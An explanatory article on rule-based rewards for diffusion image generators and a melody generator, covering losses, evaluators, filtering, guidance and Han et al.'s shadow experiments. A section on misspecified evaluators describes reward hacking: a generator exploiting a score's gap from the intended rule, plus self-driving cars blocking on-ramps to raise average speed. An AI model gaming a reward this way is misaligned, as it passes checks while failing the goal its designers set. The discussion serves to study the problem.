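# Hand-designed rewards for image and video generators that break known rules

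## What a generator is trained to match and what a rule reward adds

A generator is a model that produces new samples, such as images, videos or melodies, that resemble its training data. Its developers train it with a distribution-matching loss, which is lowest when the samples follow the same probability distribution as the data. The samples can look right and still break a well-known rule. For example, a post's shadow may be too long for the height of the sun, or a dropped ball may hover. Because people can state such rules in advance, they can write a program that checks them, or train a second network to spot violations, and add the score as a reward on top of the original training. The benefit of such a reward depends on what the original loss leaves out.

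### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models are the commonest kind of image and video generator. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave them the form on which most later systems build. The method begins by destroying training images. It adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every pixel in many small steps, 1,000 in the original paper, until practically nothing of the image remains. The steps need not run one after another, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$:

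$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is pure noise of the same size, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number fixed for each step $t$ that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last.

Training repeats one small exercise. The training program draws an image, a step $t$ and a noise sample at random, mixes image and noise by the formula, and passes the mixture to a neural network together with $t$. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, steps and noise samples, is the denoising loss:

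$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

To generate a picture, the sampler reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the noise that the network predicts and adds a little fresh noise, until the picture is clean. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt at every step. The overall layout takes shape in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones.

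Many newer systems use a variant called flow matching. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version alongside the original loss. In this version, the noisy image lies on a straight line between the noise and the clean image, and the network predicts the direction of that line. The loss is again an average squared error.

### Likelihood, KL divergence and the price of a broken rule

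The likelihood of an image under a generator is the probability (strictly, the probability density) with which the generator produces that image. A natural aim for training is to make the likelihood of the real images as high as possible. Another is to bring the generator's whole distribution close to that of the data, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

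The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimizing the divergence is equivalent to maximizing the average log-likelihood of the data, because the first term in the bracket depends only on the data and is unaffected by changes to the generator.

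KL divergence is not symmetric, and with the data in first place, it averages over real images. Giving zero probability to some kind of real image makes the divergence infinite. Producing images unlike any real one raises the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less probability for real images. Suppose every real image obeys some rule, and a generator breaks it in a share $v$ of its samples but otherwise matches the data perfectly. Its probability for each real image is then too low by a factor of $1-v$, and the divergence is $-\log(1-v)$. For a generator that breaks the rule in half its samples, that is one bit per picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so one bit is tiny compared with everything else the generator must get right about them.

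The denoising loss is closely related to this divergence but not identical to it. Computing the exact likelihood of an image under a diffusion model requires too much computation, so Ho and colleagues started from an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. That bound is mostly a sum of KL divergences, one for each denoising step. Each compares two Gaussians and reduces to the squared error in the predicted noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on $t$. Dropping the weights gives the loss above, which therefore puts less emphasis on errors at low noise levels than the bound does. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) extended the connection to all the commonly used diffusion losses, including flow matching. Each loss is a weighted sum of likelihood bounds across noise levels, and the weights differ from one loss to another.

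Many current models compute the loss on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that turns this latent back into an image. They then trained the diffusion model on latents with the same squared-error loss. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call this the de facto paradigm for large text-to-image systems, though models that work directly on pixels are coming back. In their setting, the latent is eight times smaller along each side, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image becomes a grid of 128 by 128 positions.

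Compression reduces the number of errors the loss adds up, but the sum still covers thousands of positions, 16,384 in this example. If the strip of ground that determines whether a shadow has the right length covers 40 of them, it supplies about a quarter of one percent of the terms. The loss measures only the error in noise estimates on corrupted copies of training images, never a finished sample, and none of its terms represents a shadow, a count or a trajectory.

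A generator that matched its training data perfectly would break a rule exactly as often as the data do, so one trained on photographs would never produce an impossible shadow. Real generators match their data imperfectly, and the training loss does little to correct the rule violations that result. If the training data contain violations, even a perfect match would reproduce them.

### Rules, violation rates and evaluators

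A domain rule is a property that every valid sample must have and that someone can state in advance. A design for a load-bearing bracket must form one connected piece. An image generated from the prompt "three red circles to the left of two blue squares" must match those shapes, colors, counts and positions. In a video of a ball in free fall, the distance the ball falls between consecutive frames must grow by the same amount each time.

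The violation rate is the share of generated samples that break a given rule, so 12 violations in 400 samples make a rate of 3%. It depends on the rule's tolerance, because no ball in a generated video will accelerate at an exactly constant rate. It also rises quickly when a sample has to meet several requirements. If a prompt contains five independent requirements and the generator meets each of them 90% of the time, 41% of its pictures break at least one. A low rate does not prove quality, because a rule sets only a necessary condition for a valid sample, and even an empty picture satisfies a rule against overlapping objects.

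An evaluator is anything that scores samples for obeying a rule. A rule-based evaluator is a hand-written program, while a classifier-based evaluator is a network trained on examples that people or simulations have labelled as good or bad. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical text on reward training, draws the same distinction and firmly recommends programs wherever the task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and lets its designers work out what the reward pushes the model towards. A classifier-based evaluator is only an approximation, and training can find the places where it is wrong, but it can judge qualities that nobody can write a program for, such as whether a picture is helpful or beautiful.

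*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an entirely rule-based evaluator for pictures of plain coloured shapes. Fixed colour thresholds pick out the pixels of each colour. The program treats each connected patch of one colour as a candidate object and classifies it as a circle, square or triangle from its outline. A separate function checks each requirement. For "left of", the function takes the average horizontal position of each group of objects and subtracts one from the other. The picture passes if the gap is at least a set margin. The function also returns partial credit, which rises linearly from 0 (no gap, or the wrong order) to 1 (the full margin). Partial credit is useful in training because, when every picture fails, pass-or-fail scores don't show which ones came closer.

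This evaluator can check its rules directly on the pixels because the scenes are so simple. A colour threshold can't find the dogs in a photograph, so checking a rule about dogs requires a perception model, a trained network that detects objects, text or motion in pixels. The designer then applies the rule to the network's output. The rule may still be exact code, such as "the count equals three", but the count is now an estimate. If the detector mistakes a cushion for a dog, an image with only two dogs can pass. Because a rule-based evaluator of this kind inherits the errors of a trained network, knowing that an evaluator is rule-based is little help in deciding how far to trust it.

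### Where the score can act

The simplest use of an evaluator is to filter finished samples by drawing several, scoring them all, and keeping the best one or those that pass. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains that this requires no change to the generator, but the reward has no influence while the pictures are forming, so a good one may take many attempts. Filtering can only select from what the generator already produces, so if 90% of samples violate the rules, a valid one takes ten attempts on average, and if 99.9% do, it takes a thousand.

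An evaluator can also steer sampling by influencing the picture at each denoising step, again without changing the generator's weights. If the evaluator is a differentiable network, the sampler can follow the gradient of its score, as in classifier guidance. Most rule-based programs have no useful gradient, but the sampler can instead generate several pictures at once, estimate the final reward of each partway through, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. This estimate is difficult because an evaluator written for clean pictures can judge little from a noisy, half-finished one. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its account of these methods around a look-ahead function that predicts the final reward from an intermediate state. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*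 (2026) obtains the prediction by running short continuations from each candidate. Both approaches require extra computation for every new picture.

The remaining option is to change the generator's weights so that it breaks the rules less often, even without an evaluator. The mildest version is to generate samples, keep those whose score clears a threshold, and train on them with the ordinary denoising loss. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the simplest case of a larger family. A graded version multiplies each sample's loss by a weight that grows with its reward. Policy gradients go further and make highly rewarded samples more likely without needing the derivative of the reward. Training takes a lot of compute, but developers do it only once, and each later sample takes no more compute than before. Developers can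 also combine the options, for example by filtering the output of a generator that has already had reward training.

### Staying close to the old generator

The reward measures one property, so training a generator to maximise it alone can degrade the other properties that made its pictures look right. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the generator from before reward training, called the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the generator's distribution moves away from that of the reference model, and a coefficient sets how much is subtracted for each nat of divergence. Too high a coefficient leaves the generator almost unchanged, and a very low one has almost no effect. The KL divergence over finished pictures is hard to compute, so practical methods usually add up the divergence at each denoising step instead, as Zhang, Wang and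 Zou (2026) explain in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

In this penalty the generator comes first in the KL divergence and the reference model second, so the average runs over the generator's own samples. The penalty is highest when the generator makes things that the reference model would hardly ever make. It can be small for a generator that always obeys a rule. If the reference model breaks the rule in half its samples, a generator that drops all of those and keeps the rest in their old proportions has a KL divergence of only one bit. But the penalty doesn't itself encourage the generator to obey the rule, because the reference model breaks it too, and staying close to that model preserves its faults as well as its strengths.

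### A fault in the score and its exploitation

An evaluator is misspecified when its score differs from the rule its designers meant. For example, the "left of" function compares average positions, so two red circles far to the left can make up for a third that is to the right of both blue squares. If the designers meant that every circle must be left of every square, the function is misspecified, even though its code has no bugs and it uses no trained network. The fault exists before any training, and it may almost never matter on ordinary pictures.

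Training can turn such a fault into reward hacking, where the generator raises its reward by exploiting the difference between score and rule while still breaking the intended rule. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They treat the score as a proxy for the true reward, and call it unhackable only if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any realistic pair of rewards meets that condition. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a more workable test in *Correlated Proxies*. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base model, and hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. In their traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is short journeys. Self-driving cars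 can raise the average speed by blocking a motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

That test is stricter than the everyday meaning of reward hacking. If an image generator scores higher by fooling a detector but obeys the rule as often as before, most people would call that reward hacking, but the test would not. The stricter test does explain why it can help to penalize a generator for moving away from the reference model. Designers choose a score that works on the behaviour they can picture, so its worst errors tend to be on outputs the reference model rarely produces.

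An invented example shows the difference between a fault in an evaluator and exploitation of that fault. Suppose that out of 100 samples from a generator, 30 obey the rule and pass the evaluator, 1 breaks the rule but passes anyway, and 69 fail. Filtering keeps 31 samples, of which 1 breaks the rule, and most users would accept that. Reward training gives the false pass the same reward as the correct ones, so if that kind of picture is easier to make reliably, it can come to dominate the output. A KL penalty helps here. Moving all the output onto something the reference model makes once in 100 samples produces a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats, while moving it onto the 30 correct passes can produce as little as 1.2. This advantage disappears if the reference model makes false passes as often as correct ones.

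## Shadows and shapes that must obey an exact formula

The length of a shadow on flat ground follows from three other lengths in the same picture, so a program that can measure all four can check whether the shadow's length is correct. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, used this rule and three similar ones to find out how much a generator learns from the denoising loss alone. They began with leading image generators of 2024, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Given a prompt about a palace under a bright desert sun, the models drew shadows that pointed the wrong way or duplicated the building. In another image, a toy lion in front of a mirror faced the camera, and so did its reflection. The researchers picked out these failures by hand, so the examples don't show how often such errors happened. They needed much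 simpler pictures to measure that.

### Four tasks, each with a coarse and an exact rule

The drawing program for the first task puts a sun, a vertical pole and the pole's shadow on a canvas of 32 by 32 pixels. The coarse rule is that the sun and the shadow must be on opposite sides of the pole. The exact rule is that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow must lie on one straight line. By similar triangles, this means:

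$$l_1 h_2 = l_2 h_1$$

Here $l_1$ is the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, $h_1$ is the sun's height above the top of the pole, $h_2$ is the height of the pole, and $l_2$ is the length of the shadow. If the pole is 10 pixels high and the sun is 8 pixels to its left and 10 pixels above its top, the shadow must be 8 pixels long. In the training pictures, the program always puts the sun at twice the height of the pole, so $h_1$ equals $h_2$ and the shadow is always as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole.

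The other tasks use rectangles that imitate perspective, two touching circles, and two squares, one above the other. For each task, Han and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 2,000 pictures (4,000 for the shadows). The models took no prompt and worked directly on pixels, so no compression could blur the lengths. Each used a U-Net, a common image network built mainly from convolutions (small filters that slide across the picture). They then generated 2,000 pictures per task and measured them with a program.

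The program first picks out each object by its colour. It then counts the objects and marks a picture as invalid if any are missing. In the remaining pictures, it finds key points such as the centre of the sun and the tip of the shadow, and calculates lengths from them. Han and colleagues tested the program on the training pictures, where it recovered the exact rules almost perfectly.

They summarised the results with R², the share of the variation in one side of a formula that a fitted straight line accounts for. R² would be close to 1 if every picture obeyed the exact rule.

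| Task | Coarse rule | Exact rule | Invalid pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | Sun, pole top and shadow tip in line | 30% | 0.85 |
| B: two rectangles | Nearer one longer | Lengths follow from the distances to the viewer | 40% | 0.83 |
| C: two touching circles | Different radii | One radius √2 times the other | 42% | 0.57 |
| D: two squares | Lower one larger | Lower side 1.5 times the upper | 25% | 0.79 |

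Across all four tasks, the model broke a coarse rule in only one valid picture, which had the sun and the shadow on the same side of the pole. Han and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn coarse rules and struggle with exact ones. The claim about coarse rules needs some qualification, because the count of violations leaves out between 25% and 42% of the pictures. These lacked an object that every training picture contains, or had one that the colour filter didn't detect. The coarse rule for circles is also very weak, since two circles of random size almost never have equal radii.

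The failure on exact rules is clear, but R² measures how closely the samples follow some straight line, which may not be the right one, rather than how often they break the rule. *Capturing Conditional Dependence via Auto-regressive Diffusion Models* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) repeated the shadow task. Its ordinary diffusion model also reached an R² of 0.85, but the line had a slope of 0.82 instead of 1. Han and colleagues did count the shadow pictures whose ratio of $l_2h_1$ to $l_1h_2$ was within 1% of the correct value, and found only 10. That is a severe test for pictures this small, because the longest shadows in the training data cover about 16 pixels, so an error of one pixel is 6% or more. The 10 good pictures were not copies of training pictures, so the model could produce new, correct scenes, though only rarely.

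Han and colleagues then changed the training set-up for the shadow task. R² rose from 0.19 to 0.85 between 200 and 400 passes through the training data, then stayed at about that level up to 4,000 passes. It barely changed when they increased the training set from 4,000 pictures to 20,000 and then 40,000, or when they doubled the resolution to 64 by 64. They also replaced the 14-million-weight U-Net with transformers of 33 million and 130 million weights. A transformer uses attention, which lets every part of the picture influence every other part directly. None of the transformers did much better, and one of the smaller ones did slightly worse.

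The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual quality score for image generators, can miss errors of this kind because it compares only the mean and covariance of image features. Han and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of numbers instead of images. The true pairs form two overlapping clusters, while the model's pairs form a single broad cluster with the same mean and covariance. The FID between the two sets is exactly zero, even though the numbers in a pair are related quite differently in each set.

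### What a wrong shadow costs

Such errors barely change the likelihood either. Suppose a generator of 32 by 32 colour pictures gives 20% of its probability to invalid images and otherwise matches the data perfectly. By the earlier formula, this raises the negative log-likelihood by $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ nats per picture. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so at 3 bits per value the total is 9,216 bits, or about 6,400 nats. The invalid images account for roughly one part in 29,000 of that. If the generator drew the right shadow only one time in five, the increase would be $\ln 5 = 1.6$ nats. Predicting all the colour values 0.1% more efficiently would reduce the total by four times that amount.

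However, the figure of three bits per value applies to photographs. A scene of three flat-coloured objects contains only a few dozen nats of information, mostly in the choice of colours, so a wrong shadow matters more there. The small penalty for a wrong shadow can explain why training corrects other errors first. It explains less well why a model stops improving after 400 passes through the data, because a perfect match still requires every shadow to be right.

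Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a model's distribution over whole pictures can be arbitrarily close to the true one in KL divergence while its distribution for one part given another is arbitrarily far off. In the shadow task, the model could match the overall distribution well and still give the wrong shadow for a particular sun. But KL divergence over the whole picture equals the divergence for the first part plus the average divergence for the second part given the first. The average error in the shadow therefore can't exceed the error in the whole picture. The huge errors in the proof can only occur for suns that are very rare in the data, so the proof doesn't explain why shadows are wrong for ordinary ones.

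### How wrong pictures arise

If the low cost explains only part of the failure, the rest must come from the way a network learns and samples.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, traced some impossible pictures to models blending separate clusters of training data. In their simplest test, they trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and it sometimes produced values in the gaps between clusters. The error came from the model's estimate of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy sample raises its probability fastest. The model estimates the score by predicting the noise. Between two clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The network learned a smoother version of that switch, so some samples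 stopped partway. When the researchers used the true score instead, no samples landed in the gaps.

The same team then trained a model on pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared in its own column half the time and never anywhere else. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that blending can also produce useful combinations that the training data lack.

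Blending doesn't explain the two squares well, though. Suppose one valid picture has squares with sides of 6 and 9 pixels, and another has sides of 10 and 15. A blend halfway between these sizes has sides of 8 and 12, which also obey the rule. Combining the upper square from the first picture with the lower square from the second gives sides of 6 and 15, which break the rule.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe how a network could make such a mixture. They studied networks built only from convolutions, without attention, where each output pixel depends on a limited neighbourhood of the noisy picture. The best such a network can do is compare that neighbourhood with patches from the training pictures and pull the pixel towards the patches that match best. Pixels that are far enough apart move independently at each step.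 The result is a mosaic that looks right wherever patches meet but may not fit together as a whole.

Kamb and Ganguli's formula for this process has no trained weights. Given the same starting noise, it predicted the individual pictures that trained networks produced, with a median r² of about 0.95 on four standard image sets. It also reproduced errors such as clothing with the wrong number of sleeves or animals with the wrong number of legs, which they attribute to neighbourhoods that become too small late in sampling. The predictions were less accurate for networks with attention, with an r² of about 0.77 on one of the image sets. Han and colleagues' U-Net also had attention, so a strict mosaic can't fully describe it.

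Attention lets a network relate distant parts of an image, but the network may not learn to do so. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square, with the top and bottom rows adding up to the same sum. They kept 200 of the 670 valid combinations out of the training data. The sums matched in 20.6% of a U-Net's pictures and about 90% of a diffusion transformer's, but nearly all of the transformer's correct pictures repeated combinations from its training data. For both networks, fewer than 0.5% of the pictures showed a valid combination from outside the training set.

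To see what the networks relied on, Lu and colleagues measured the local dependency ratio, which is how strongly the output for one digit responds to changes in that digit's own region, as a share of its response to changes anywhere. The ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training in the U-Net, but in the transformer it started high and fell as the sums began to come out right. They found the same preference for local information in simple networks that connect every input to every output, and concluded that the preference comes from training, not from an inability to link distant regions.

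Lu and colleagues' explanation depends on rules that can't be detected from any pair of symbols. If a row of brackets must contain an even number of each kind, knowing one bracket doesn't help predict another, and only the complete row shows whether it is valid. Han and colleagues' tasks are different because the size of one square determines the size of the other. A network that predicts each part locally could therefore improve its predictions much more by using information from elsewhere in the image. This may be why Han and colleagues' model learned the relations roughly, while Lu and colleagues' U-Net did no better than chance on rows of 16 brackets.

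*The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) varied the difficulty of the rule by dividing pictures of 36 black or white pixels into groups of different sizes, each of which had to contain an even number of black pixels. A diffusion transformer learned the rule after about 1,000 training steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. It did not learn the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The model also eventually began to copy training pictures, at a time that depended on the size of the training set and hardly at all on the rule. With 4,096 training pictures, copying began after roughly half a million steps. If the rule is hard, the model can therefore start producing valid pictures by copying before it has learned the rule. More training data delayed the copying enough for the model to learn the rule for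 groups of six.

Wang and colleagues also found that a rule can span the whole picture and still be easy to learn. Their model learned to produce exactly $K$ pixels of one colour among the 36 about as fast as it learned the easiest even-number rules. A count is a simple sum, whereas the even-number rule depends on a product of all the pixels in a group. By that standard, a ratio of 1.5 between two squares should be easy too. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues rounded each pixel to black or white before checking the rule, which removed small errors, while Han and colleagues measured lengths on a continuous scale. An R² of 0.85 is consistent with a model that has learned the relation but draws it imprecisely. If so, 40,000 training pictures would not necessarily help, since the problem isn't that the model starts copying its training pictures before it has learned the rule.

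*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 thesis, reports a similar limit for rules arranged in levels. In its experiment, a diffusion model trained on 1,024 samples learned the lower levels of a five-level system but never the top two, which would have required about 10,000 samples. The model's outputs became consistent as a whole only once it started to copy the training data.

### Whether the loss or the network is at fault

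Han and colleagues blame the training objective, which they describe as "not compatible with rule conformity", and support this with a theorem. In their mathematical model, a picture consists of separate patches. The first contains a fixed pattern multiplied by a random number $\zeta$, and the second contains another fixed pattern multiplied by $1-\zeta$. The strengths of the two patterns therefore always add up to 1. The network estimates the score of patch $p$ as:

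$$s^{(p)}(x_t)=-\frac{1}{\beta_t^2}\,x_t^{(p)}+\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sigma\!\left(\langle w_r^{(p)},x_t^{(p)}\rangle\right)w_r^{(p)}$$

Here $x_t^{(p)}$ is the noisy content of patch $p$, $\beta_t$ is the amount of noise, $w_r^{(p)}$ are the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. Han and colleagues prove that training this network does not eliminate the error in the rule if the patches have many more dimensions than the network has neurons. For the simplest version, with one neuron per patch and a linear $\sigma$, they show that the two estimated strengths are wrong on average and vary from sample to sample, although their sum should be constant.

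The formula for patch $p$ uses nothing from any other patch. Suppose the strengths of two patterns must add up to 1, but noise makes each look like 0.6. A network that received both patches could choose estimates that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5, but this one estimates each strength separately and may reach a total of 1.2. No training objective could fix that, because the part of the network that estimates each strength never receives information from the other patch.

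Han and colleagues' formula for the true score supports this reading. It combines the evidence from both patches, and its two estimated strengths add up to exactly 1 at every noise level. An unrestricted network that reached the minimum of the denoising loss would learn the true score and therefore obey the rule. The theorem thus establishes a limit of this particular network, not a conflict between the loss and the rule.

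The theorem doesn't explain Han and colleagues' experiments very well either. They say the theorem's network mimics the structure of a U-Net, but the U-Net they trained had attention, and so did the transformers they tried next. All of these models could link the sun to the shadow, but none learned the exact rule, which is evidence about training in practice.

Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping a denoising loss and changing how the network generates the picture. Their model draws one patch at a time, and each new patch depends on the finished ones. When the patches were large enough to keep the sun and the shadow apart, and the model drew the sun first, R² rose from 0.85 to 0.92. When the model generated both regions at the same time, R² fell to 0.68. The method does not always help. For the two squares, the researchers deliberately chose small patches that cut through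 the shapes, and R² was 0.82, below the 0.85 of their ordinary diffusion model. But the order of generation had a large effect under the same kind of loss, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss alone causes the problem.

They also compared the models' training losses, after correcting for the different number of patches. The patch-by-patch model followed the shadow rule better than the ordinary model did, and its loss was lower in about 76% of training steps. It followed the rule for squares less well, and its loss was lower in only 12% of steps. This suggests that the denoising loss reflects how well a model follows these rules to some extent, although other differences between the models also affect it.

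Kamb and Ganguli point out that a network that minimised the denoising loss exactly on its finite set of training pictures could only reproduce those pictures. It would draw no wrong shadows, but it would also draw no new pictures. Both originality and rule violations therefore come from falling short of the minimum. Developers want the network to produce new combinations of sun and pole but no new relation between sun and shadow. The denoising loss on the training pictures does not distinguish between these two kinds of novelty, so which kind appears depends on the network and the course of its training.

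This evidence suggests that the loss has the right optimum but provides only a weak training signal for following rules, while networks and training tend to get local detail right first. Wang and colleagues found the same sequence of rule learning and copying in transformers that generate images pixel by pixel and are trained with a different loss, so the problem isn't unique to diffusion. That loss also matches distributions, so distribution matching in general could still be part of the cause. A reward for the rule would strengthen the signal, but it can't supply information that the network's design prevents it from receiving.

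### Steering and filtering with a weak classifier

Han and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the exact rules, then used them to steer each sampling step through classifier guidance and to filter finished pictures. They did not retrain their generator with a reward. For each task, a program drew 2,000 correct pictures and two further sets of 2,000 that obeyed the coarse rule but broke the exact one, and the classifier was trained to tell the three sets apart.

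| Task | R²: plain | R²: guided | R²: filtered | Error: plain | Error: guided | Error: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shadow | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| B: rectangles | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C: circles | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| D: squares | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The error score adds the fitted line's distance from the correct one to the scatter of the samples, so lower is better. Both methods helped on every task, but neither came close to fixing the problem. The circles had the largest gain in R², from 0.57 to 0.67, but still had the worst results of the four.

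The classifiers were poor. Their accuracy in sorting clean pictures into the three sets was 60 to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier used for guidance must also work on noisy pictures, where accuracy was only 51 to 63%. Correct and incorrect pictures differ by a pixel or two in one length, while colours and positions vary freely. Han and colleagues also passed the pictures through CLIP, a widely used pretrained image network, and its representations of the three sets were almost inseparable.

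A filter of that quality lets many bad pictures through when good ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated pictures obey the exact rule, and the classifier correctly judges 70% of each kind. It keeps 70 good pictures and 270 bad ones, so only 21% of the pictures it keeps obey the rule. At 80% accuracy, the share is 31%, and at 60% it is 14%. Near misses are probably the hardest to reject, and a generator that has roughly learned the rule produces many of them.

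Guidance also has a timing problem. By the time the noise is low enough for the classifier to measure a difference of one or two pixels, the layout is largely settled. For the circles, guidance worked best when Han and colleagues switched it on only for the last 20 of the 1,000 steps, which suggests that the classifier's earlier signals were of little use.

Aithal and colleagues built a filter that needs neither a classifier nor knowledge of the rule. At each step, a diffusion model implies a prediction of the finished picture. In samples that end up between clusters, this prediction keeps changing at a stage when it has normally settled. Rejecting the samples with the most unstable predictions removed 95% of the pictures with repeated shapes and kept 95% of the others. With 5% of pictures faulty to begin with, that would leave a violation rate of about 0.3%. The filter was weaker on the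 hands, where it removed 80% of the faulty pictures and kept 81% of the good ones. They did not test it on lengths. The prediction for a shadow one pixel too long may settle as firmly as the prediction for a correct one, so the filter might not catch the error.

For Han and colleagues' tasks, the program that graded the results was already a far better evaluator than a classifier. It measures the lengths almost exactly and could have filtered the finished pictures on its own. A strict filter would have been slow, since only 10 of the 2,000 shadow pictures came within 1% of the rule. Retraining the generator with the program's score as a reward could raise that share, but Han and colleagues did not try it. They point out that exact rules for real scenes are often hard to define and detect. That difficulty would rule out their classifiers too, because a classifier's training examples also have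 to come from a known rule.

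## Melodies held to the rules of music theory

Almost a decade before Han and colleagues' study, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a program's score to retrain a generator of melodies rather than pictures. In *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, they further trained a melody-composing network on hand-written rules of music theory. They called the method RL Tuner and published an extended version in 2017 as Sequence Tutor. Melodies make a clean test because the generator's output is a list of notes. A program can check whether a note belongs to C major without a perception model, which avoids measurement errors.

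### Why a next-note predictor repeats itself

The generator was a recurrent network, which processes a melody one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Jaques and colleagues trained it on melodies from 30,000 songs stored as MIDI, a file format that records notes instead of sound. They divided each bar into 16 steps. At each step, the network assigned a probability to each of 38 events: 36 pitches, a "note off" that begins a rest, and a "no event" that lets the current note or rest continue.

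The loss at each step was the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the real next event. Over a melody, these losses add up to the melody's negative log-likelihood, so training fitted the network to the distribution of the songs, as it does with image generators.

The trained network correctly predicted 92% of events in melodies held back from training, but many of these events were easy to predict, because a quarter note takes up four steps and three of them are "no event". When the network composed its own melodies, 63.3% of its notes belonged to an excessive run of the same note.

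The difference arises because such a network always continues a real melody in training, where the loss covers one step at a time, but continues its own output when composing. Once it has played a note several times, the melody so far resembles a passage of repeated notes, so another repeat is a reasonable prediction. If the network repeats the note with a probability of 80% each time, the run lasts four more notes on average, and at 90% it lasts nine more. A modest error in the one-step predictions can therefore more than double the length of a run.

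Melodies wander for a similar reason. To return to an opening theme after four bars, a model must use information from 64 steps earlier, and the return affects only a few of the predictions in the loss. Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet (2017), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, found this weakness in most systems of the time. The music matched the style of the training songs but had no larger form, such as a verse and refrain.

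### The rules and the frozen copy

Jaques and colleagues took most of their rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. Their program rewarded or penalised the following properties:

- Every note belongs to the same key.
- The melody begins with the tonic, the home note of the key, and returns to it near the end.
- No tone sounds more than four times in a row, unless a rest or a held note intervenes.
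- The melody does not correlate strongly with itself at a delay of one, two or three beats. The penalty starts at a correlation of 0.15.
- The melody moves mostly in small steps, with some larger harmonious intervals. It avoids awkward intervals and jumps of more than an octave.
- After a leap of a fifth or more, the melody leaps back or moves gradually in the opposite direction.
- The highest note occurs only once, and so does the lowest.
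- Bars contain motifs, or short musical ideas. The program counts any bar with at least three different notes as a motif.
- Motifs return later in the melody.

Most of these are not domain rules in the strict sense, because a good melody can break them. Jaques and colleagues say as much: they do not claim that the rules are complete, necessary or even interesting. A generator that maximised this score could produce dull or ugly music without a single violation. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network, the reference model, and added its log-probability to the reward for each note:

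$$r(s,a)=\log p(a\mid s)+\frac{r_{MT}(s,a)}{c}$$

Here $s$ is the melody so far, $a$ is the next event, $p$ is the reference model's probability, and $r_{MT}$ is the score from the music rules. A smaller constant $c$ gives the rules more weight relative to the reference model. The main experiments used $c=0.5$.

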